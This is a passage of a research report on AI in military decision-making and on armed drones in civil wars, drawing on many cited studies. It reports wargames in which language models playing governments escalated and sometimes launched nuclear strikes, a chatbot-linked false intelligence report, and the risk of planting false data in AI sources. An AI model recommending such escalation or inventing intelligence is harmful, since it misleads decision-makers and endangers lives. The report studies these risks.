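
time to decide = warning − analysis − transmission

where *warning* is the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival, *analysis* is how long staff need to make sense of it, and *transmission* is how long an order takes to reach the troops. With 30 minutes of warning, 15 of analysis and 5 of transmission, the leader has 10 minutes. If AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, the leader has 20. But if the enemy's AI also lets it attack with only 15 minutes of warning, the leader is left with 5.

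The outcome therefore depends on what rivals do, and on whether an army uses the minutes it saves to think or to strike sooner. Central Command's chief has said the aim is to decide "faster than the enemy can react". A government that watched Iran lose its supreme leader on the first day has reason to fear the same. It may plan to strike first, or let junior commanders fire without orders if they lose contact with the capital. Both make war by mistake more likely, and fear of a fast enemy could lead a government to take these steps even if it had no AI of its own.

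Kempkey and colleagues identify shorter decision times as one of five factors that recur in several of their routes from small wars to catastrophe. They therefore judge this factor to be among the most useful to work on, but they do not estimate how much shorter decision times will become.

### Language models as leaders

The claim that AI gives aggressive advice rests mainly on simulated crises in which language models play governments. Most later work starts from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2) played each of three scenarios ten times, for a total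 of 150 games.

All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that lacked the training that makes a chatbot cautious. One of its explanations for a strike was "We have it! Let's use it." The study had no human players, so it can't show that people would have done better.

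Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and about three quarters of the games escalated to threats to use long-range ones. All-out nuclear attacks happened but were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing. Euronews (2026) understated the result when it described the models as almost always threatening to use nuclear weapons.

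Payne's study had no human players either. The nearest comparison is Reid Pauly's 2018 study of US government wargames from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in these games. This suggests that the models are more aggressive than people, but the scenarios differed, and the officials knew that colleagues were watching.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and co-authors, 2024) directly compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with versions of GPT in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, to a degree that depended on the model and its instructions. The models also failed to imitate people convincingly. Telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This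 is better evidence than Payne's of a gap between people and models, but it suggests the gap is much smaller.

How much escalation a model recommends also seems to depend on its supplier. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. A defence ministry that picks a model on price could therefore unknowingly choose one that recommends more escalation.

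These games may not predict what would happen if a government used these models. The games begin with armed rivals and a menu that includes nuclear weapons, which may lead a model to respond as if it were writing a war story, and nobody dies if the model is wrong. Companies have also replaced every model in these studies with newer ones. Most importantly, governments mostly use such models to summarise documents and draft options, and a person can reject an aggressive option.

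The results are also easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) made two simple changes to how such a game used its models, neither requiring technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their finding makes accidental escalation less worrying, because a careful ministry can fix the problem, but a ministry that wants belligerent advice can presumably get it just as easily.

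The games justify testing a model before an army relies on it, but they do not show that AI advice has made any government more aggressive, or that it usually would.

### When people believe the machine

People may act on a machine's bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this with a simulated drone task. Participants saw briefly flashed images, judged whether each target was an enemy or an ally, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

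The participants were students and members of the public, who had seen the images only briefly and had no reason to think the robot was useless. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at using AI, so an army would need to either train them thoroughly or give them no training at all.

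Experiments on officials give less cause for concern. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Across three studies, including one with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The study of civil servants took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, so the officials may have been unusually wary. They were also making decisions about schools and staff, without an enemy or a deadline. Paul Lushenko's surveys of senior American officers in 2023 likewise found considerable distrust of AI-enhanced weapons, but officers who express distrust in a survey may still follow a machine's advice in combat.

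Some military crews have acted on mistaken machine advice in combat. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as missiles, and its crews, who had been trained to trust it, had very little time to question it. The Patriot's software was much simpler than today's AI, but the crews were working in conditions close to those of a crisis, and no laboratory experiment has reproduced those conditions.

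In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report produced using AI circulated through the US military. It wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, 2026).

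The cause of the error is uncertain. Torpey writes that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot that made up the claim. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, and notes that the story depends on four anonymous sources. Either way, staff treated a false report as reliable enough to plan an operation against a nuclear power's ship.

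In 1993 the United States did much the same thing without AI when it accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The intelligence was false, and after a standoff that lasted weeks, inspectors searched the cargo and found none. With a chatbot, one analyst can more quickly produce reports that look thorough, so their superiors have more of them to check.

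### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning is the closest precedent, because it also required people to judge within minutes whether a machine was right. American satellites and radars watched for Soviet missiles and constantly picked up signals that might be missiles. When staff could not dismiss a signal immediately, officers at several command posts held a conference to evaluate it. They held 1,152 of these conferences between 1977 and 1984, about one every two and a half days. Every signal they evaluated was a false alarm, and people recognized this each time before anyone launched a weapon.

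The best-known false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario of a full Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane meant to carry the president in a nuclear war. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes. The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip produced warnings of thousands of missiles. The numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, which helped reveal the fault.

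In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a new Soviet satellite warning system to report first one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He relied on knowledge of how governments behave, which was not built into the warning system.

This record shows how reliable the checks had to be. If people had had a 99.9% chance of recognizing each alarm as false, the chance of getting at least one of the 1,152 wrong would still have been about 68%. One such mistake would not have started a war by itself, because more senior officers and finally the president would have had to make it too. But those later checks also took time, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in well under half an hour.

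AI could reduce the number of false alarms and still make the system more dangerous, because people who see fewer false alarms may be more likely to believe the next one. Suppose staff face 144 false alarms a year and believe one in 10,000. They will believe a false alarm about once every 70 years. If AI removes nine tenths of the false alarms, but staff now trust the system so much that they believe one in 500 of the rest, they will believe one about every 35 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk depends on how staff respond to alarms as well as on how accurate the software is.

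The comparison with early warning is limited because those alarms concerned one kind of event, which satellites and radars could confirm independently. A language model that summarises intelligence may make a false claim that no second sensor can check. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a related risk, that AI anywhere in the chain of sensors and analysis could give leaders false confidence in what they see. A promise that people will control nuclear weapons, like the one the American and Chinese presidents made in 2024, does not remove these risks, because the person giving the order may be acting on a machine's mistake.

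Some governments may go further and automate the launch itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that could partly automate retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. They think such systems may appeal most to weaker nuclear powers that are falling behind, which are also the least able to afford a good warning system.

### How AI could help in a crisis

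Machines might also prevent mistakes that people make under pressure. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, believed it was descending to attack. They had about seven minutes after its take-off to decide whether to fire. An automated warning that the data contradicted their belief might have saved the airliner if the crew had heeded it.

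Similar software could have helped in Minab. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some. An automatic comparison with public maps would have found the school. These checks rely on different abilities from the ones Maven uses to recognise objects. According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The figures are old and the software has probably improved, but they are a reason to use AI to check human judgements before using it to replace them.

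Better analysis could also help leaders avoid misjudgements, as Kreps argues, but only if the machine accurately models how people behave. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's warning that a machine that treated every leader as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A machine trained on human writing may also pick up human biases, and an enemy could try to manipulate it by planting false information in sources it is likely to draw on.

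Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. This is perhaps the most promising use and also the least urgent, since nobody has to act on the result within minutes and people have time to check it. In 2021 American researchers spotted more than 100 new missile silos in a Chinese desert in commercial satellite pictures. Software could search a whole continent for such changes every week, which would make cheating on a treaty harder and so make states more willing to sign one. The method works for silos and shipyards, but it cannot check compliance with limits on software.

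Kempkey and colleagues also expect tools for verification and crisis management to offset some of the danger, but they leave open whether these will keep pace with the weapons. That depends partly on what governments buy. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get features to prevent it because they rarely ask for them. Palantir added a check for outdated intelligence within months of the strike on the school, which suggests that the Pentagon could have had one before the war if the contract had required it.

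## Exported drones and civil wars

Few governments fighting rebels own anything like the Maven system. Many have instead bought armed drones from abroad, usually medium-altitude models that can fly for 12 hours or more and carry guided missiles. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) names Turkey as the main exporter. Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025) reports that African governments have signed at least 15 agreements to acquire military drones every year since 2020. The best-known model is the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) describes as generally cheaper or better than its rivals.

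### Why drones might make civil wars worse

In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue that drones make rebellion easier, foreign intervention cheaper and quick victory harder. They support this with cases, not a statistical test.

A group considering rebellion has to expect to survive the government's response. Governments used to hold almost all air power, since a military helicopter costs several million dollars and needs a trained crew. A commercial drone that can drop a grenade costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. In Myanmar, one rebel engineer builds drones in a cave using a 3-D printer.

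But Myanmar's rebels took up arms because of the 2021 military coup. Their drones came later and helped them keep fighting. Governments also get the better drones. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025) point out in *The Myth of the Gamechanger* that the larger models cost too much and need too much training for most rebels without a foreign sponsor. A government can use them to spot a rebellion early, as Schwartz and colleagues accept. But drones don't always stop a rebellion. In January 2024 a Congolese drone strike killed the intelligence chief of the M23 rebels, and the rebellion still grew.

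One argument is that a foreign government can intervene in a civil war without risking its soldiers, by supplying drones or flying them itself. China did not want to send troops to Myanmar but has given the ruling generals drones. Rwanda has used drones to help M23, which failed in 2012–13 without air support but captured the two largest cities in eastern Congo in early 2025.

The Congolese case is weaker evidence than it looks, because UN experts estimated in 2024 that Rwanda also had 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers in the area. Foreign governments armed both sides of civil wars throughout the Cold War, so some of the drones they send now probably replace guns or mercenaries they would have sent anyway.

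Drones may also prolong wars, because an army under constant watch can't easily gather troops for a surprise attack, and the defenders can hit anyone who advances in the open. A longer war can kill more people even if it is no more intense. Suppose a war kills 1,000 people a month and has a 4% chance of ending in any given month. On average, it will last 25 months and kill 25,000 people. If drones cut that chance to 2%, it will last 50 months on average and kill 50,000, unless they also reduce deaths per month.

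In two recent wars, however, drones helped end the fighting. In Syria, the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had been making drones since 2019. In late 2024 it used them in an offensive that overthrew the government in under two weeks, after 13 years of war. Drones were only part of the reason, because the Syrian army was already weak and its Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere. In Libya, foreign governments supplied drones to both sides in 2019 and 2020. The resulting stalemate led to a ceasefire in October 2020 that has mostly held. A stalemate can persuade both sides to negotiate if neither expects to do better by waiting.

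### Sudan

The war in Sudan began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that the army had once used against rebels. Both had few drones at the time, so the war is poor evidence that drones start civil wars. It is much better evidence of how drones affect intervention and the way wars are fought.

Iran has supplied the army with its Mohajer-6 and Zajil-3 drones, and Egypt has supplied it with Turkish TB2s. The RSF has Chinese-made drones, which Schwartz and colleagues say came from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE denies arming the RSF. ACLED, which collects reports of political violence, also lists Turkey and Russia among the army's suppliers and says the RSF gets its drones via UAE-linked networks that run through Ethiopia, Chad and Libya, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier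 for civilians* (2026). With so many suppliers, little would probably change if one government stopped selling.

At first the drones mostly helped the army, which already had fighter jets, while the RSF had no air force. Kurtz and colleagues counted 373 drone strikes by the army up to January 2025 and 31 by the RSF. The army used its drones to follow RSF units and hit them more precisely than its jets could, which helped it retake much of Omdurman in 2024 and the city of Wad Madani in January 2025. The RSF's leader partly blamed Iranian drones for the loss of Wad Madani. But the drones had a range of about 200 kilometres, so the army used them mainly around Khartoum. It also still needed ground offensives to recapture the cities.

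The RSF then caught up. Only 12 of its 56 recorded drone missions in the first eleven months of 2024 hit their target, but it later obtained larger drones. In May 2025 it struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from the front, and in October it captured El-Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Kurtz and colleagues had expected the army's air dominance to keep hampering the RSF unless it got better air defences or aircraft, or learned to hide from the drones. Schwartz and colleagues, writing in the same month, thought drones had already made the two sides more even and so prolonged the war. Their view fits the later fighting better, though the RSF also had plenty of infantry and artillery.

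ACLED found that drones killed at least 2,670 people, including combatants, in Sudan in 2025. That was a 600% increase on 2024, while drone attacks rose by only 81%. The average attack therefore killed almost four times as many people as in 2024 (7 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 3.9). Larger drones and more crowded targets are likely reasons, although better reporting could also explain some of the increase.

The UN human rights office counted at least 2,230 civilians killed in Sudan between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them (about 73%) by drones, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). The pace of drone killings increased in the autumn, with at least 306 people killed in the first three weeks of October. allAfrica's *Drone Strikes Killed At Least 306 People in Three Weeks* (2026) reports that strikes by both sides hit markets, hospitals,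 power stations and camps for displaced people. The 2026 figures come from the UN office and cover only civilians, so they don't show whether total drone deaths have risen.

Some of these people would have died even without drones, because both sides also have artillery and the army has jets. But artillery has to be within range of its target, and the RSF has no working air force. Without imported drones, it could hardly have struck cities far behind the front.

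### Ethiopia and the Sahel

Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* counted at least 943 civilians killed by drone strikes in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024. Inkstick's *Drones Are Ramping Up Death Tolls in African Conflicts* puts Ethiopia's share at nearly 500 people, killed in at least 26 incidents. The total is a minimum because many strikes happen where journalists and investigators cannot go. In Sudan alone, drones killed far more civilians in the first ten months of 2026 than *Death on Delivery* counted in all six countries over three years.

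Drones had more effect on the fighting in Ethiopia than almost anywhere else in Africa. In 2021 forces from the northern region of Tigray advanced towards the capital, Addis Ababa, across fairly flat country with long supply lines. Government drones found them easily and helped to drive them back. That December the government stopped its counter-offensive at the border of Tigray, where the mountains would have given the Tigrayans cover. The war went on until November 2022, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that cheap drones made the government less willing to negotiate. That is plausible but hard to test, because a government that is winning on the ground also has less reason to make concessions.

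Kurtz and colleagues explain such differences by asking who has advanced drones, whether the other side fights in the open, and whether the land offers cover:

| Conflict | Who had advanced drones | How the government's opponents fought | Terrain | Effect of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2021 | Government | In the open | Fairly flat, until Tigray's mountains | Helped to reverse an advance |
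| Mali | Government | Mostly as guerrillas | Open in the north, more cover in the centre | Little change in the balance of power |
| Chad | Government | In columns of vehicles from abroad | Open desert | Probably deter attacks |
| Sudan, to January 2025 | Both sides, but mainly the army | In the open, along fronts | Cities and open country | Helped the army to regain ground |

Mali's army received its first TB2 drones in late 2022. It carried out 21 drone strikes in the following year and 48 in the year after, when casualties reached 318, about 60% of them reportedly civilians. In two years the authorities reported only one successful strike on a senior enemy leader. French forces had earlier killed many jihadist commanders in Mali without stopping their groups from growing, and French officers admitted that civilian deaths from drone strikes helped those groups recruit. By late 2025 the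 main jihadist group was strong enough to blockade fuel supplies to the capital.

Kurtz and colleagues think the drones make Mali's military government more popular because they are a visible sign of a modern army. If so, the purchase has strengthened rulers who took power in a coup, even though it has not made the country safer.

Chad is the best example for defenders of these sales. Its rebels have had to drive hundreds of kilometres across the desert from neighbouring countries to reach the capital, as they did in 2006 and 2008. French aircraft bombed one such column in 2019. Chad bought Turkish drones in 2023 and soon used them against a rebel base in Libya. The main rebel group there scattered, although a Libyan faction was also arresting its members. In late 2024 Chad decided to end the French military presence. The drones probably reduced both the risk of a rebel attack and the country's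 dependence on France. They also gave the ruling family, which has been in power since 1990, another way to stay in power.

### A quick victory in Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan, but ethnic Armenians had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked, and within 44 days had recovered much of the land it had lost. It used Turkish TB2 drones, as well as Israeli drones that dive into their targets. Schwartz and colleagues report that TB2s destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan also turned old crop-dusting planes into drones and flew them over the front, so that Armenian air-defence crews would switch on their radars and reveal their positions.

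Schwartz and colleagues treat Azerbaijan's quick victory as an exception to their claim that drones prolong wars. They argue that drones allow quick victories when the opponent has few drones, poor air defences, or troops who don't disperse and hide. Azerbaijan's wealth and much larger military budget also mattered.

Drones can shorten a war and still increase violence, if the war would not have happened without them. The front had moved little for 26 years before Azerbaijan attacked, and weapons that could break through it must have made an attack more tempting. The war killed more than 6,000 soldiers in six weeks. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the territory in about a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

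### Whether arms imports cause civil wars

Governments that expect a rebellion buy weapons to prepare for it, so arms imports that come before a civil war may not have caused it. To account for this, researchers look for what economists call an instrument, which is something that changes how many weapons a government buys but is unrelated to whether it expects to fight rebels.

*The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) tested whether arms imports make civil conflict more likely, using purchases of weapons that are no use against rebels, such as warships, satellites and anti-submarine weapons. Fear of an uprising gives a government no reason to order these, but governments that buy them also tend to buy tanks, aircraft and artillery to keep their forces balanced. The study used each country's imports of the first group to predict its imports of the second,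 then tested whether the predicted imports were followed by civil conflict. It also used a second method, which estimates the effects of imports and conflict on each other at the same time. With both methods, the study found that imports made conflict more likely, and the second method also confirmed that looming conflict leads governments to import more.

The size of the effect depends on the country. In an unstable, poor country with a recent conflict and large excluded groups, going from no imports to the highest level in the data raises the yearly chance of a new conflict from 59% to 80%. In a stable, rich country, the same increase raises it from 0.09% to 0.6%, which is nearly seven times as high but still tiny. Few governments increase imports that much, and multiplying imports by 2.7 adds only about 2.3 percentage points in the high-risk country.

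The result is doubtful if whatever leads a government to buy warships also makes civil war more likely. A foreign enemy might do both, for example, by threatening the coast and paying rebels. Pamp and colleagues control for disputes with other states, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also warn that their method is of little use for judging the effect of weapons bought specifically to deter rebels, which are the purchases that defenders of the arms trade have in mind.

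*Out of the ashes, into the fire* (Magesan and Swee, 2018) covered 191 countries from 1970 to 2008 and found that buying American weapons made civil war more likely to start but made repression less likely. When American inflation is high, the dollar tends to fall, so American weapons become cheaper for foreigners. Regular buyers respond to the lower prices more than occasional buyers do, so the study compared how political violence changed in the two groups after years of high inflation.

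One explanation is that the purchase signals that the government is ready to use force, so opponents who would otherwise have put up with repression decide to fight. In the working paper *Is Happiness Really a Warm Gun?* (Magesan and Swee, 2023), the weapons had no effect on how long wars lasted. The estimated effect on whether a country was at war is only weakly statistically significant, and it is very large. Doubling purchases would raise the chance of war by about 5 percentage points, although countries were at war in only 14% of the years studied.

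American inflation was highest during the oil crises of the 1970s and early 1980s, and those crises may have affected regular buyers differently for reasons unrelated to weapons. The paper controls for regional shocks and American aid. But Christian and Barrett showed in 2017 that a well-known study of food aid with a similar design could have mistaken long-term trends for an effect, and this paper could have made the same mistake.

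In *Open or Cease the Fire*, He, Wang and Liu (2025) used a similar method, based on changes in the Chinese exchange rate, but found the opposite result, that Chinese arms reduced civil conflict. They suggest that the weapons deter rebels and that new arms industries give people jobs. Both findings could be correct, because China and the United States sell to different governments. Exchange rates may also be a poor guide to the effects of weapons.

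Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, used data from 1960 to 2022 on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the new drones are going. They found that new conflicts were more likely in years when a country received unusually large arms deliveries. Doubling deliveries was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the yearly risk of a new conflict, which averages 3.2%. They found no instrumental variable strong enough to use, so they checked whether conflicts came before deliveries and found no sign of it. This makes it less likely that wars caused the deliveries, but a government that foresaw a war two years ahead could have ordered weapons that arrived just before it began.

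Weapons can also make an existing war deadlier. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) studied small arms, which most of these studies leave out. When a civil war ends, countries still at war import more small arms, for reasons unrelated to their own fighting. The study estimates that a 1% increase in these imports leads to about two more battle deaths a year.

Together, the studies suggest that arms imports somewhat raise the risk of civil war in countries already close to one, and make little difference elsewhere. The evidence for drones is weaker. Most of the data predate the recent boom in drone sales, and the arms import figures that Pamp and colleagues and Balestra and Caruso used measure weapons by what they cost to produce, so a few cheap drones barely change the totals. In Africa, small deliveries had no clear link with conflict. That may mean that drones are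 fairly harmless, or that production cost is a bad measure of what they can do.

### Drones and terrorism

The strongest statistical evidence in favour of armed drones concerns terrorism. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied all 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. They compared terrorism before and after each country obtained drones, allowing for changes that affected every country, and found significantly less afterwards. Drones can watch a suspect for hours, and fear of them may force militants to move less and avoid telephones.

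However, governments may buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, in which case terrorism would often have fallen anyway. The early owners also included some of the world's most capable armed forces, such as those of the United States and Israel, which have far better intelligence than Mali. By contrast, *Merchants of Death*, by Auer and Meierrieks, found that arms imports in general increased terrorism across 179 countries. Drones may differ from other weapons because they are more precise, but that advantage depends on knowing whom to attack.

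### How much AI these drones contain

The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, published a story calling the TB2 "AI-enabled", but this overstates the role of AI. The TB2 can take off, follow a route and land by itself, but people on the ground study its video, choose the target and fire. The deaths in Sudan and Ethiopia are therefore mainly evidence about the effects of cheap, remotely controlled drones.

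In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target and killed someone, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve every attack.

Greater autonomy would remove some of the limits on drones in these wars. A TB2 has to stay within about 150 kilometres of its control station, and both sides in Sudan use Chinese jammers to break the link between drones and their operators. A drone that can find its target without an operator doesn't need that link. If the RSF's 56 missions in 2024 had succeeded as often as AI-guided drones reportedly do in Ukraine, 39 to 45 would have hit their targets instead of 12. The real gain would be smaller, because the army also shot drones down, and autonomy does little to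 prevent that.

Autonomous drones would also need fewer trained people. Sudan's army apparently took more than a year to bring its TB2 drones into combat. Software that did more of the crew's work could shorten such delays and let rebels without a foreign sponsor use better weapons. It would also weaken foreign sponsors' control over their clients, because a government that provides the crews can withdraw them if its client starts bombing hospitals.

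Autonomy would help least with the hardest task in a guerrilla war, which is telling fighters from civilians. Software can learn to recognise a truck with a machine gun on it, and could search the Chadian desert for a column of them better than a tired operator. It can't identify a man on a motorcycle in central Mali as a jihadist rather than a farmer if even his neighbours are unsure. An army that relied on it there could carry out many more strikes with no better idea of whom it was killing, and the French experience in Mali suggests that this would bring the insurgents more recruits.

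Sellers could use a drone's software to limit the harm it does. Unlike a rifle, a drone can be programmed to stay inside an agreed area or to record every strike. Drone Wars UK wants exporting governments to investigate civilian deaths caused by the drones they sold and to publish the results, and strike records would make those investigations much easier. But a buyer that dislikes such conditions can go to another supplier, so the conditions would work only if Turkey, China, Iran and the UAE all required them.
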